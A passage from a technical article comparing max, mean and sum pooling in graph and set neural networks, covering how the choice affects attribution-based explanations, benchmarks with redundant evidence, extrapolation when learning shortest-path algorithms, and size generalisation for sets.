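| 10 | under 0.001% | 10% |

A larger $p$ fixes the leak but also takes relevance away from B, the neighbour the repair was meant to help. No fixed $p$ is safe for all degrees. With $p = 4$, the healthy neighbours again get half of the relevance once there are 1,250 of them. The Shapley value also leaks, but only up to a limit. In this example, the fifty healthy neighbours together get 19%, and they would never get more than 20% however many were added, because they only share in the slice from 0 to 1.

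The other repair, which they propose themselves, treats the backward pass through max pooling as a search that gives relevance only to inputs that would lead to a similar prediction if chosen as the maximum. Suppose the network's score is the aggregate minus 2, so the original messages give a score of 3. If B's 4 were the maximum, the score would be 2, which still means "sick". If C's 1 were the maximum, the score would be −1, which means "healthy". A and B therefore share the relevance and C gets none, and this would hold however many neighbours like C there were.

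The proposal leaves some choices open. "Similar" could mean the same class, as here, or a score within some distance. A distance of 0.5 would exclude B again. The relevance could be split between A and B equally or in proportion to their messages.

Assigning credit is harder with several channels. In the three-channel example, the aggregate is (5, 3, 6), a vector that no neighbour sent. If the prediction needs high values in all three channels, no single neighbour produces a similar prediction, and a search that tries whole neighbours would credit none of them. A search that works channel by channel would avoid this, but it would need a definition of "similar prediction" that works when only one of 64 numbers changes.

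Baldassarre and Azizpour illustrate the rule with a drawing but report no experiment with it. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* does test its search on infection data, but that search looks for the walks through a network's layers that LRP scores as most relevant. It does not decide how a maximum should divide its relevance.

A cruder method, which needs no new propagation rule, removes the winning neighbour, runs the network again, and repeats until the prediction changes. With a threshold of 2, removing A leaves a maximum of 4 and removing B then leaves 1, so the method stops after two removals and returns both sick neighbours. With several channels, the winner could be the neighbour with the most relevance at each step. For a person with $s$ equally sick neighbours, this takes about $s$ extra runs, far fewer than computing the Shapley value requires.

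### Whether naming one neighbour is a mistake

The one-source explanation can be defended. If A supplied the maximum in every channel, the network computed its output from A's message, and an explanation that included B would describe something that happened in the imagined epidemic but not in the network. Anyone debugging the network needs to know which message it used.

But people also use explanations to predict what would happen if something changed. A health worker who reads that A caused the infection may isolate A and expect the person to stay healthy. In the task, the person would still become sick because of B, and the max network would still predict this because B's 4 would become the maximum. So the explanation is incomplete about both the epidemic and the network's behaviour. It shows where the number came from but not what would change the prediction.

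Logic has convenient terms for this. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a good explanation should be both sufficient (keeping only this part of the graph preserves the prediction) and necessary (removing this part changes it), and it measures both with quantities from causal inference. For two sick neighbours, the candidates come out as follows:

| Explanation | Sufficient | Necessary |
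|---|---|---|
| A alone | yes | no |
| B alone | yes | no |
| A and B | yes | yes |
| All neighbours | yes | yes |

By this standard the right answer is A and B, the smallest set that passes both tests. Occlusion does so badly here because it removes neighbours one at a time, which tests whether each one is necessary, and no single neighbour is necessary when the evidence is redundant.

### Redundant evidence in benchmarks

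Most comparisons of explanation methods score them against a ground truth, the part of the graph that should explain the prediction. Redundancy makes it unclear what that part is. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned about this and built new benchmarks, including a version of the infection task. *GraphFramEx* (2022), an evaluation framework, lists five pitfalls that these benchmarks were meant to avoid.

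The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the argument that an explanation method should not be expected to return a whole pattern if the network can recognise the pattern from part of it. A popular benchmark attaches a "house" of five nodes to a random graph and treats the entire house as the ground truth. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) showed that the square or the triangle inside the house leads to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. A method that returns only the square may therefore describe the network perfectly and still receive a lower score.

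Studies on infection data have dealt with multiple sources in different ways:

- He and colleagues explained only nodes with a unique shortest path from an infected node. On these, their exact search recovered 99.07% of the true paths in a sum network, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate search.
- *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, a comparison by Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, scored each explanation against every valid path and kept the highest score.
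- *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* simulated the same epidemic 1,000 times and accepted every chain of infection with a probability above 5%.

The restriction to unique paths is reasonable for comparing two search algorithms, but it removes the cases where pooling matters most. A rough calculation from that experiment's settings suggests that the restriction excludes about one in ten of the nodes one step from an infection and more than a third of those two steps away. The 99.07% figure is therefore not evidence about people with two sick neighbours.

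Which kind of pooling looks easier to explain can depend on the scoring rule. The usual score, plausibility, is the chance that a random node in the ground truth gets a higher attribution than a random node outside it, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. Consider a person with 2 sick neighbours, A and B, and 20 healthy ones. In a max network all the credit goes to A, while in a sum network A and B get equal credit.

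| Ground truth | Credit to A only | Equal credit to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Best match out of A or B | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the benchmark happened to use B as the ground truth, the max network's explanation would score slightly worse than guessing. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) warns that results can be misleadingly weak in this way when several explanations are valid but the comparison uses only one. The best-match rule fixes this but overcorrects slightly, scoring the incomplete explanation above the complete one. Requiring both neighbours would be better for anyone who wants to know all the possible sources.

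Another option is to avoid the problem when generating the data. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a generator whose ground truths should contain no redundant explanations. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but real contact networks can contain redundant explanations. A method that does well on the generated data may therefore still fail where two people could have caused the same infection.

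### Tests that delete part of the graph

Real datasets rarely come with a ground truth, so researchers often delete the supposed explanation, or delete everything else, and check whether the prediction changes. Deleting the explanation runs into the same problem with redundancy. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* recounts an objection by Faber and colleagues that if either of two patterns is enough for a class and a graph contains both, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so the deleted pattern looks unimportant.

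Testing an explanation by deleting everything else works well for a max network with two sick neighbours, because A alone is enough to keep the prediction. The test can fail with a sum readout, even when the explanation is perfect. Longa and colleagues trained networks to classify whether a random graph had one, two, or more than two star-shaped patterns attached. They used a sum readout because networks with a mean readout couldn't learn to count the stars. When they gave the trained networks the stars without the random graph, all the networks predicted "more than two", even for a single star.

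They conclude that the networks relied on more than the stars. More generally, they warn that with a sum readout the total depends on the number of nodes, so a small explanation produces a smaller total than any graph seen in training. A low score may then reflect the change in size rather than a bad explanation. A mean or max readout avoids this problem, although cutting out part of a graph can still create an input unlike the training data.

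The choice of test also affects which method wins. According to the same 2023 review, *GraphFramEx* found the plain gradient best overall on ten real datasets, using tests that delete or isolate the explanation. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Scarcity of Benchmarks for Graph XAI*, got a very different result with ground truths. They selected molecules from existing datasets so that a certain substructure was present in one class and absent from the other, and trained the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which sums over neighbours. These are the plausibility scores for one class in four of their fifteen benchmarks:

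| Benchmark | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Class activation mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| charlie | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| delta | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| echo | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

A score of 0.14 is much worse than guessing and means that the atoms in the substructure consistently had smaller gradients than the other atoms. Saturation could produce this pattern, as in the capped network, where the gradient vanishes once there is enough evidence. Saturation would also be consistent with the better scores of integrated gradients on all four benchmarks, but the scores alone can't confirm that it is the cause.

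Class activation mapping, which was best on 13 of the 15 benchmarks, measures each node's contribution to the score at the final readout. If the readout is a sum followed by a linear layer, each node's share is what it added to the score, as in the easy case at the start of this section. The method can't be used in the same way after a max readout, where most nodes add nothing.

### How much the architecture matters

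Longa and colleagues tested twelve explanation methods on eight architectures. Two of these, GCN and Set2Set, have the same message-passing layers and differ only in the readout. GCN uses a linear one (the paper calls it a sum in one place and a mean in another), and Set2Set uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. On a task where the networks had to detect a grid attached to a random graph, both were at least 97% accurate, but the plausibility of their explanations differed widely:

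| Explanation method | GCN | Set2Set |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.684 | 0.197 |
| Grad-CAM (a gradient-based form of class activation mapping) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| PGExplainer (trains a second network to pick edges) | 0.407 | 0.703 |
| SubgraphX (searches for important subgraphs) | 0.648 | 0.823 |

They take GCN's better average as a hint that linear readouts are easier to explain. The last two rows show the opposite, so the tendency depends on the method. The ground truth also has the weakness described above, since a single square from the grid is enough to recognise the class.

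Their results for GIN don't support a simple rule about sums either. GIN was the hardest architecture to explain overall when classifying whole graphs, but its explanations were the best at preserving the network's predictions when classifying nodes. It sums neighbours' vectors in both cases, so the aggregator alone can't account for the difference.

None of this directly compares max with sum. GraphSAGE can use max pooling, but the study ran it with the mean, and Longa and colleagues note a lack of research on how aggregation affects explanations. The infection task would suit such a comparison. One could train networks that differ only in the aggregator and score their explanations separately for people with one sick neighbour and people with two or more, using all the sick in-person neighbours as the ground truth. Max and sum should score about equally well with one sick neighbour, but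 with two, the max networks should score lower under every method that credits only the winning neighbours, unless the sum networks have learned to cap the count.

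## Shortest paths on graphs larger than those seen in training

Finding shortest paths takes many steps, whereas the infection task takes only one. Each step uses the results of the previous one, so errors can build up. Unlike in the case of two sick neighbours, usually only one neighbour determines the right answer.

### One step of Bellman–Ford

Suppose that every edge has a length and we want the shortest distance from one node, the source, to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a classic method for this, starts with a distance of 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. It then repeats the same update at every node $v$:

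$$d_v \leftarrow \min\Big(d_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $d_u$ is neighbour $u$'s current distance from the source and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The neighbour with the smallest $d_u + w_{uv}$ is $v$'s predecessor, the node just before $v$ on the shortest path. After $k$ updates, the distance is correct for every node whose shortest path has at most $k$ edges.

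Take a node with three neighbours:

| Neighbour | Distance from the source | Edge to $v$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The new distance is 7 and the predecessor is A, although B is closer to the source and C is closer to $v$. If $v$ gains twenty more neighbours, each with a total of 20, the minimum is still 7, but the sum of the totals rises from 26 to 426 and their mean from 8.7 to 18.5.

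A layer with min pooling can copy this update. The message function adds two numbers and the aggregator takes the smallest result. Max pooling works equally well if the messages are negated, since the largest of −7, −9 and −10 is −7. The twenty extra neighbours don't change the result because none of them offers a shorter route. A neighbour with a total of 6 would correctly reduce the distance to 6.

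### From 20 nodes to 100

Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained networks to imitate the algorithm step by step, applying the same layer each time. They used 700 training graphs of 20 nodes, 100 from each of seven types, and tested on 35 graphs each of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. The networks learned breadth-first search at the same time, which marks the nodes that the source can reach. These are the accuracies after the last step:

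| Pooling | Predecessor, 20 nodes | Predecessor, 50 nodes | Predecessor, 100 nodes | Reachability, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| Mean | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 21.4% |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% | 98.6% |

Mean pooling is nearly as good as max pooling on graphs with 20 nodes, the training size, so testing only at that size would have shown little sign of the problem at 100 nodes.

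Veličković and colleagues attribute the sum network's failure to messages that explode in magnitude on larger graphs. The network's mean squared error on the distances rose from 0.16 at 20 nodes to 4.7 at 50 and infinity at 100, where the max network's error was 0.24. Repeated steps make the problem much worse than in the infection task. If neighbourhoods are five times as large as in training and every step passes the excess on, the values are 5 times too large after one step, 25 times after two and 3,125 times after five.

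The sum network's 98.6% for reachability, despite its infinite error, may not be very informative. By the last step, the source can reach nearly every node in most of these graphs, so a network that marked every node as reachable would also score highly. The average over all steps, which penalises marking nodes too early, was 94.7% for the sum network and 99.9% for the max network.

One suggested explanation for the mean network's 21.4% is that most of its capacity went to shortest paths. Dilution may also have contributed, because a single reachable neighbour changes the mean less when a node has more neighbours.

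The set-up may have favoured max pooling. The paper describes the message and update functions as linear maps. If that description is complete, the aggregator was the max network's main source of non-linearity, and the other two networks had very little. The mean network's 93.2% on small graphs suggests that this wasn't a serious handicap there, but more flexible functions would make the comparison fairer.

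The network still makes errors with max pooling. On graphs of 1,500 nodes, 75 times the training size, it predicted the right predecessor 67.7% of the time. A path is right only if every predecessor along it is right, so if the errors were independent, the network would recover about 2% of paths with ten edges.

### Larger graphs and larger neighbourhoods

A graph with more nodes can have longer paths, larger neighbourhoods or both, depending on which of the seven types it is. A node has at most three neighbours in a ladder and four in a grid, however large the graph is. A four-community graph consists of four dense random groups with a few edges between them, so its neighbourhoods grow as the groups grow.

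The mean degrees below are calculated from the recipes for generating the graphs, assuming grids of 4 × 5 and 10 × 10 nodes and excluding each node's edge to itself. All accuracies are for predecessors predicted with max pooling on 100-node graphs, after the last step. Veličković and colleagues trained one network on all seven graph types, one on trees alone, and one on Erdős–Rényi graphs alone, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected by an edge.

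| Test graph | Mean degree, 20 nodes | Mean degree, 100 nodes | Trained on all types | Trained on trees | Trained on Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1.9 | 2.0 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 63.3% |
| Ladder | 2.8 | 3.0 | 91.5% | 92.6% | 65.9% |
| Grid | 3.1 | 3.6 | 83.8% | 91.4% | 70.8% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 4.1 | 6.6 | 89.7% | 85.9% | 93.9% |
| Four-caveman (four thinned-out cliques) | 1.3 | 7.3 | 87.0% | 72.1% | 90.0% |
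| Barabási–Albert | 7.0 | 8.6 | 88.6% | 75.8% | 92.9% |
| Four-community | 3.0 | 17.6 | 79.7% | 64.0% | 86.4% |

The network trained on all graph types does worst on four-community graphs, which the paper attributes to the change in degree. It does second worst on grids, which the paper attributes to long chains of decisions. The main reported figure of 88.8% therefore reflects both kinds of difficulty.

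The other two networks help separate the effects of degree and path length. The one trained on trees gets worse almost steadily as the mean degree rises. Path length can't explain this, because a ladder of 100 nodes has much longer paths than a four-community graph. Degree may not be the whole explanation, because a tree has only one path between any two nodes and so never requires a comparison of routes. The network trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs handles large neighbourhoods but fails on trees and ladders, where paths are long.

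Larger neighbourhoods hurt a max network because each added neighbour is a new candidate with a slightly different total, not a copy of an existing one. The network's estimate of each total is slightly off. With seventeen candidates, the second-best is more likely to be close enough to the best for the network to pick it by mistake.

For sum pooling, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, kept path length and neighbourhood size apart. They trained networks to do breadth-first search on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested them on two kinds of graph in which the search takes dozens of steps. One kind was mazes, with about two neighbours per node, and the other was chains of 16-node cliques, with about fifteen. They trained 23 networks that average the neighbours' vectors and 23 that sum them:

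| Pooling of the neighbours' vectors | Perfect on mazes | Perfect on chains of cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| Sum | 23 of 23 | 8 of 23 |

The sum networks failed on long searches only when the neighbourhoods were also large. In this paper's typical failure, the network follows the search correctly for a number of steps and then marks nodes as reached before the search gets to them. Both versions also received the maximum of the neighbours' "reached" marks, which is all that breadth-first search needs, so the sum networks failed even though the right answer was among their inputs. That extra input may also explain why mean pooling did so well here and so badly in the 2019 experiment.

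With a second training procedure, which blocks gradients from flowing between steps, 13 sum networks were perfect on the chains of cliques, up from 8.

### Why the minimum belongs in the aggregator

A sum network isn't incapable of finding a minimum. It could send $e^{-m}$ instead of each total $m$, add these up, and take the negative logarithm:

$$-\log\big(e^{-7} + e^{-9} + e^{-10}\big) \approx 6.83$$

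This is close to 7, and adding twenty totals of 20 leaves it at 6.83. But the network would have to learn an exponential and a logarithm that stay accurate for values outside the training range.

ReLU networks can fit a curve where they have training data, but they extrapolate it badly because their output becomes nearly straight beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a trained two-layer ReLU network approaches a linear function along any straight line away from the origin. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and infinitely small training steps, but ordinary networks behaved similarly. When the researchers fitted straight lines to the outputs just outside the training range, more than 96% of the fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line.

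With min pooling, the learned part of the network only has to compute $d_u + w_{uv}$, which is linear. Xu and colleagues hypothesise more generally that a network extrapolates well if its architecture or input features already contain the task's non-linear steps, so that it only has to learn linear ones. Even for linear functions, their proof of extrapolation assumes training examples in every direction from the origin, and in experiments the errors were much larger when some directions were missing.

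They tested the idea on shortest paths, training on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes and testing on graphs of 50 to 70. No path in either set had more than three edges, so unlike in the 2019 experiment, longer paths can't explain the errors. Networks with min pooling extrapolated better than those with sum pooling. Errors were highest when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

Their proof for graph networks concerns a simpler task, finding the largest degree in a graph. The network that extrapolates uses sum pooling at the nodes to count each node's neighbours, and a max readout to choose the largest count. A network that uses a sum in both places does not extrapolate well.

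The positive result has conditions. It covers one-layer networks in the same idealised setting, and all nodes must have identical features. The training graphs must also vary enough. For each graph, write down four numbers:

- the maximum degree
- the minimum degree
- the maximum degree times the number of nodes that have it
- the minimum degree times the number of nodes that have it

These lists, taken as vectors, must span all four dimensions. Cycles don't meet this condition. Every node in a cycle has degree 2, so a network that always outputs 2 would fit a training set of cycles perfectly without learning anything about degree. In the experiments, networks trained on cycles, ladders or graphs where every node has degree 4 had higher errors, while training on trees, general random graphs or complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other, worked well. The maximum and minimum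 degrees of a complete graph are always equal, so the lists for complete graphs can't span four dimensions. Their good results therefore suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary.

*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) uses max pooling for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford. It also tries sum pooling on tasks where all nodes and edges start out identical, because max pooling treats any number of identical neighbours as one and would fail on such tasks.

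### Guarantees for graphs of any size

Choosing the right aggregator makes extrapolation possible, but training could still produce a network that only works on small graphs. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved a condition that rules this out for networks with min pooling, trained with a loss that adds a penalty for every non-zero weight. The training set is a small, specially chosen set of graphs, nearly all of them simple paths. If the loss on this set is close enough to its minimum, the network carries out a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps on every graph with non-negative edge lengths, with a relative error at most proportional to the gap between the loss and its minimum.

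The proof works by counting non-zero weights. Implementing Bellman–Ford takes a certain number of them, and no network with fewer can fit the training graphs. A network near the minimum must therefore have exactly that many, and the training graphs nearly determine the values of those weights.

For two steps of the algorithm in a two-layer network, the predicted number of connections is ten. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) looked for these ten in a trained network with 18,240 connections. They scored each connection with several attribution methods, which here assign credit to weights instead of neighbours. Every method recovered the predicted ten except the plain gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. When a network also learned breadth-first search, the recovered connections showed that it used a shortcut, working out reachability from the shortest-path distance.

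The experiments by Nerem and colleagues show that min pooling isn't enough by itself. They trained two-step networks with and without a penalty on the size of the weights, a practical substitute for counting them. On a mixed test set that included complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also tested on random graphs with an average degree of 5, which changes the graph's size but not its neighbourhoods. To take six steps, they ran the two-step network three times:

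| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

At two steps, graph size makes almost no difference to either network. Their results differ over repeated runs, because errors accumulate in the network without the penalty.

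*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) also varied the number of neighbours, comparing random graphs whose average degree stays constant with random graphs whose degree may grow. As the graphs grew from 64 to 1,024 nodes, the error fell from 0.0035 to 0.0030 when average degree stayed constant and rose from 0.0034 to 0.0038 when degree could grow. Neither kind of growth made much difference to a min network trained in this way. However, these tests cover only two or three steps, so they provide little evidence about long paths.

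Their theory reduces the training set for $K$ steps to $K+1$ path graphs and uses a penalty that gradient descent can minimise directly, but the edge lengths in those graphs grow exponentially with $K$. Neither paper proves that gradient descent will find a network with a low enough loss, but a user can check this by measuring the loss after training.

Wittig and colleagues also give general conditions under which a finite training set is enough for graphs of every size. Min, max, mean and a normalised sum meet them, but a plain sum does not if degrees are unlimited. A plain sum can output a node's degree, which can be any whole number, and no finite set of examples can include a value close to every whole number. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so sum networks lack this guarantee but will not necessarily fail.

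A sum network can learn Bellman–Ford exactly if no node has more than $D$ neighbours, for some fixed $D$. Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* for a design that gives each neighbour's message its own slot in the vector. Adding the vectors then keeps the messages separate, so the update function can compare them. The design needs $D^2 + 1$ slots, or 401 for twenty neighbours. The guarantee doesn't cover nodes with more than $D$ neighbours. The proof also assumes infinitely wide networks, and the experiments only cover the simpler task of passing a message through a graph.

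### The predecessor as an explanation

In the example with three neighbours, min pooling takes its value from A, so the gradient and winner-take-all relevance credit only A. This leaves out nothing that the answer depends on, since B's route has length 9 and the answer is 7. In the example with two sick neighbours, the same kind of explanation left out one who could have caused the infection alone. A is the predecessor on the shortest path, so repeating the explanation at each predecessor traces the whole path back to the source.

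Occlusion also measures the extra length of the best detour. Removing A raises the distance from 7 to 9, so A scores 2. Removing B, C or any of the twenty distant neighbours does not change the distance.

In a trained network with many channels, max pooling can select a different neighbour in each channel, so whether the network relies on the predecessor needs checking. Veličković and colleagues tested this in their max network with a method similar to GNNExplainer, taking the incoming edge with the largest weight as the explanation for a node being reachable. That edge came from the true predecessor in 93.9% of cases, and 82.2% of the paths contained no error. They did not run the same test on the sum network.

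Some of the 6% may not be real errors. The test was on reachability, which ignores edge lengths, so two neighbours can be equally good predecessors if the search reaches both at the same step. The paper does not state whether choosing either one counted as correct.

For shortest paths, the same paper largely avoids ties by drawing edge lengths at random from the real numbers between 0.2 and 1, so there is almost certainly only one shortest path. Whole-number lengths make ties common. For example, a grid of 10 × 10 nodes with equal edge lengths has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners.

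Suppose B's edge has length 5 instead of 7, so that A and B both have a total of 7. The distance is still 7 and the network can still get it right, but there are now two correct predecessors. The attributions have the same problem as with two equally sick neighbours. The training labels also have to break ties, and the benchmark that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi use always does so by choosing the neighbour that comes first in the node numbering. A network can't learn that choice from the graph's structure, and a correct explanation that identifies the other neighbour would count as wrong.

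Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, point out that networks of this kind normally return one solution even when several are correct. Their method for Bellman–Ford changes the training data to reflect several solutions, then samples candidates from the network's output and checks each one. If the distances are already accurate, a simpler way to find all the predecessors of a node $v$ is to compute $d_u + w_{uv}$ for every neighbour $u$ and list the neighbours whose total equals $d_v$. With learned distances, the comparison needs a tolerance about as large as the network's error, which will also admit some near-ties, such as a neighbour with a total of 7.01 when $d_v$ is 7.

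## Sets and point clouds of growing size, and the limits of max pooling's invariance

A larger graph can have longer paths as well as larger neighbourhoods. A set, such as the points of a 3D scan or the words of a film review, has no edges, so only the number of elements can grow. A network for sets treats the whole set as one neighbourhood. It applies the same small network $h$ to every element, pools the results into one vector, and computes its prediction from that vector.

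### What max pooling ignores

Suppose that the pooled vector of a set $S$ has $K$ channels, with $u_k = \max_{x \in S} h_k(x)$ in channel $k$. The following conditions are exact:

- Adding an element $x$ leaves the pooled vector unchanged if and only if $h_k(x) \le u_k$ in every channel.
- Removing elements leaves it unchanged if and only if every channel keeps at least one element that reaches $u_k$.

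A copy of an existing element always meets the condition for adding. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) relied on this when they classified handwritten digits as sets of 256 pixels. If a digit had fewer pixels, they repeated one of them to fill the set, and it didn't matter which.

New elements that are not copies leave the max-pooled output unchanged only if none of their values exceeds the current maximum in its channel. If they are drawn from a distribution, some will set new maximums. The table gives expected values for $n$ independent draws in a single channel. The positive part of a number is the output of a ReLU applied to it.

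| $n$ | Max of normal draws | Sum of their positive parts | Mean of their positive parts | Max of uniform draws from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.999 |

From 10 to 1,000 standard normal draws, the maximum roughly doubles while the sum grows a hundredfold. Max pooling is therefore much less sensitive to size than sum pooling, but it still depends on size. The maximum of normal draws keeps growing because normal values have no upper limit, whereas the maximum of uniform draws is already close to its upper limit after 100 draws.

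With more channels, a new element is more likely to change the max-pooled output. In one channel, a fresh draw added to $n$ others is the new maximum with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 64 independent channels, the chance that a new element sets the maximum in at least one of them is 99.8% for the 11th element, 47% for the 101st and 6% for the 1,001st. The channels of a trained network aren't independent, so the real figures will differ, but adding an element to a small set will rarely leave a wide network's pooled output unchanged.

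### Growing a set with zeros or with copies

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies when a network trained on small inputs also works on large ones. The first step in its framework is to decide which large sets should count as equivalent to a given small one. Zero-padding treats (3, 1) as equivalent to (3, 1, 0, 0), which suits a task like adding up a shopping bill, since free items don't change the total. If only the proportions matter, as in finding the average age of a population, duplication is suitable, and (3, 1) is equivalent to (3, 3, 1, 1).

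A network is compatible with one of these rules if equivalent sets always give the same output:

| Pooling | Zero-padding | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Compatible if $h(0) = 0$ | Not compatible |
| Mean | Not compatible | Compatible |
| Max | Not compatible in general | Compatible |

Zero-padding leaves the sum unchanged only if $h(0) = 0$, and the bias terms in $h$ usually make $h(0)$ nonzero. If $h(0)$ is 0.01 in some channel, 900 added zeros increase that channel's sum by 9. Zero-padding changes the maximum when all the values in a channel are negative. For example, (−3, −1) has a maximum of −1, but (−3, −1, 0, 0) has a maximum of 0. This can't happen if $h$ ends in a ReLU and $h(0) = 0$.

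Compatibility only concerns exact equivalence, and a larger sample from the same population is not an exact copy of a smaller one. Levin and colleagues therefore also require continuity, meaning that sets close to each other should give similar outputs. Max pooling is continuous if the distance between sets is the largest difference between paired elements, but not if it is the average difference. For example, the average difference between a set with a single 1 and $n - 1$ zeros and a set of $n$ zeros is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, but their maximums are 1 and 0 at every size. Mean pooling is continuous under both distances.

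They illustrate this with untrained networks with random weights, applied to growing sets of standard normal draws. The mean network's output approaches a limit, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the outputs of the sum and max networks diverge. If the draws came from a bounded range, the max network's output would converge too, although the theory doesn't give a rate.

### Two tasks with different winners

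Levin and colleagues compared the three kinds of pooling on two types of task. They trained networks that were identical except for the pooling, ten times each.

| | Population statistic | Largest distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of each set | Draws from a normal distribution | Points on a random circle in the plane |
| Set size in training | 500 | 20 |
| Largest set size in testing | 4,500 | 200 |
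| Ranking, best first | Mean, max, sum | Max, mean, sum |

The population statistics were entropy and mutual information, which depend on the distribution and not on the number of draws. In one version, the draws had 32 dimensions and extra variance in one direction, and the network had to estimate the mutual information from the sample. The three networks made similar predictions with 500 draws, but with 4,500 the sum network's outputs were far too large.

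The max network's errors may arise because the maximum of a sample tends to grow with the sample's size. The largest of 500 normal draws is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a max network can estimate the spread of a distribution from its extremes. But the largest of 4,500 draws is about a fifth further above the mean. A network that learned to estimate spread from the extremes of 500 draws would overestimate it at 4,500, even though the distribution is the same. Nobody has checked whether the trained networks do this.

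On the circle, no point can be more than 1.5 from the origin, because the radius is 0.5 and the centre is 1 away. The farthest of twenty random points is already 1.49 away on average, so growing the set to 200 points hardly changes the right answer or the values that max pooling selects. The max network was very accurate at both sizes, while the sum network's outputs again became much too large.

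Neither target is a total, so the sum network's last place in both tasks says little about tasks that require one.

A target that stays consistent across sizes can still be hard to learn. In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) assume that the target combines the same patterns with the same weights at every size. A pattern might be the average of a feature or an interaction among a few elements. The learner trains on $N$ examples of one size and must be accurate at that size and every larger one.

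How fast the error falls depends on how quickly the more complex patterns lose importance. If their contribution falls only as a power of their complexity, the error at the training size falls as a power of $N$, but the error across all sizes falls only as a power of $\log N$. No method can do better in the worst case. If the error is proportional to $1/\log N$, for example, halving the error reached with a thousand examples takes a million examples. If the contributions fall exponentially and fast enough, the error across sizes again falls as a power of $N$.

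This contrast is strongest for small sets. For sets of $d$ elements with $r$ features each, the error at the training size falls as $N^{-\tau/(\tau + rd)}$, where $\tau$ measures how quickly complex patterns lose importance. With $\tau = 2$ and $r = 1$, the exponent is 0.5 for two elements but 0.004 for 500, so the guarantee for large sets is very weak even at the training size. The theory also doesn't compare aggregators.

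### Three distances between sets

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, put a number on how much a change to a set can change the pooled vector. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than some constant times the distance between the inputs. For sets, this depends on the choice of distance, and they consider three:

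- **Earth mover's distance.** Each set has a total mass of 1, divided equally among its elements. The distance is the least work, or mass times distance moved, that turns one set into the other.
- **Matching distance.** Each element of the smaller set gets its own partner in the larger set. The distance is the sum of the gaps between partners plus the size of every leftover element, for the pairing that makes this total smallest.
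- **Hausdorff distance.** Every element of either set has a nearest element in the other set. The distance is the largest of these gaps.

Suppose the original set is {1, 3}, which has a sum of 4, a mean of 2 and a maximum of 3. The table shows three ways of enlarging it.

| New set | Earth mover's | Change in mean | Matching | Change in sum | Hausdorff | Change in max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
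| {1, 1, 3, 3} | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| {0, 1, 3} | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 3, 9} | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

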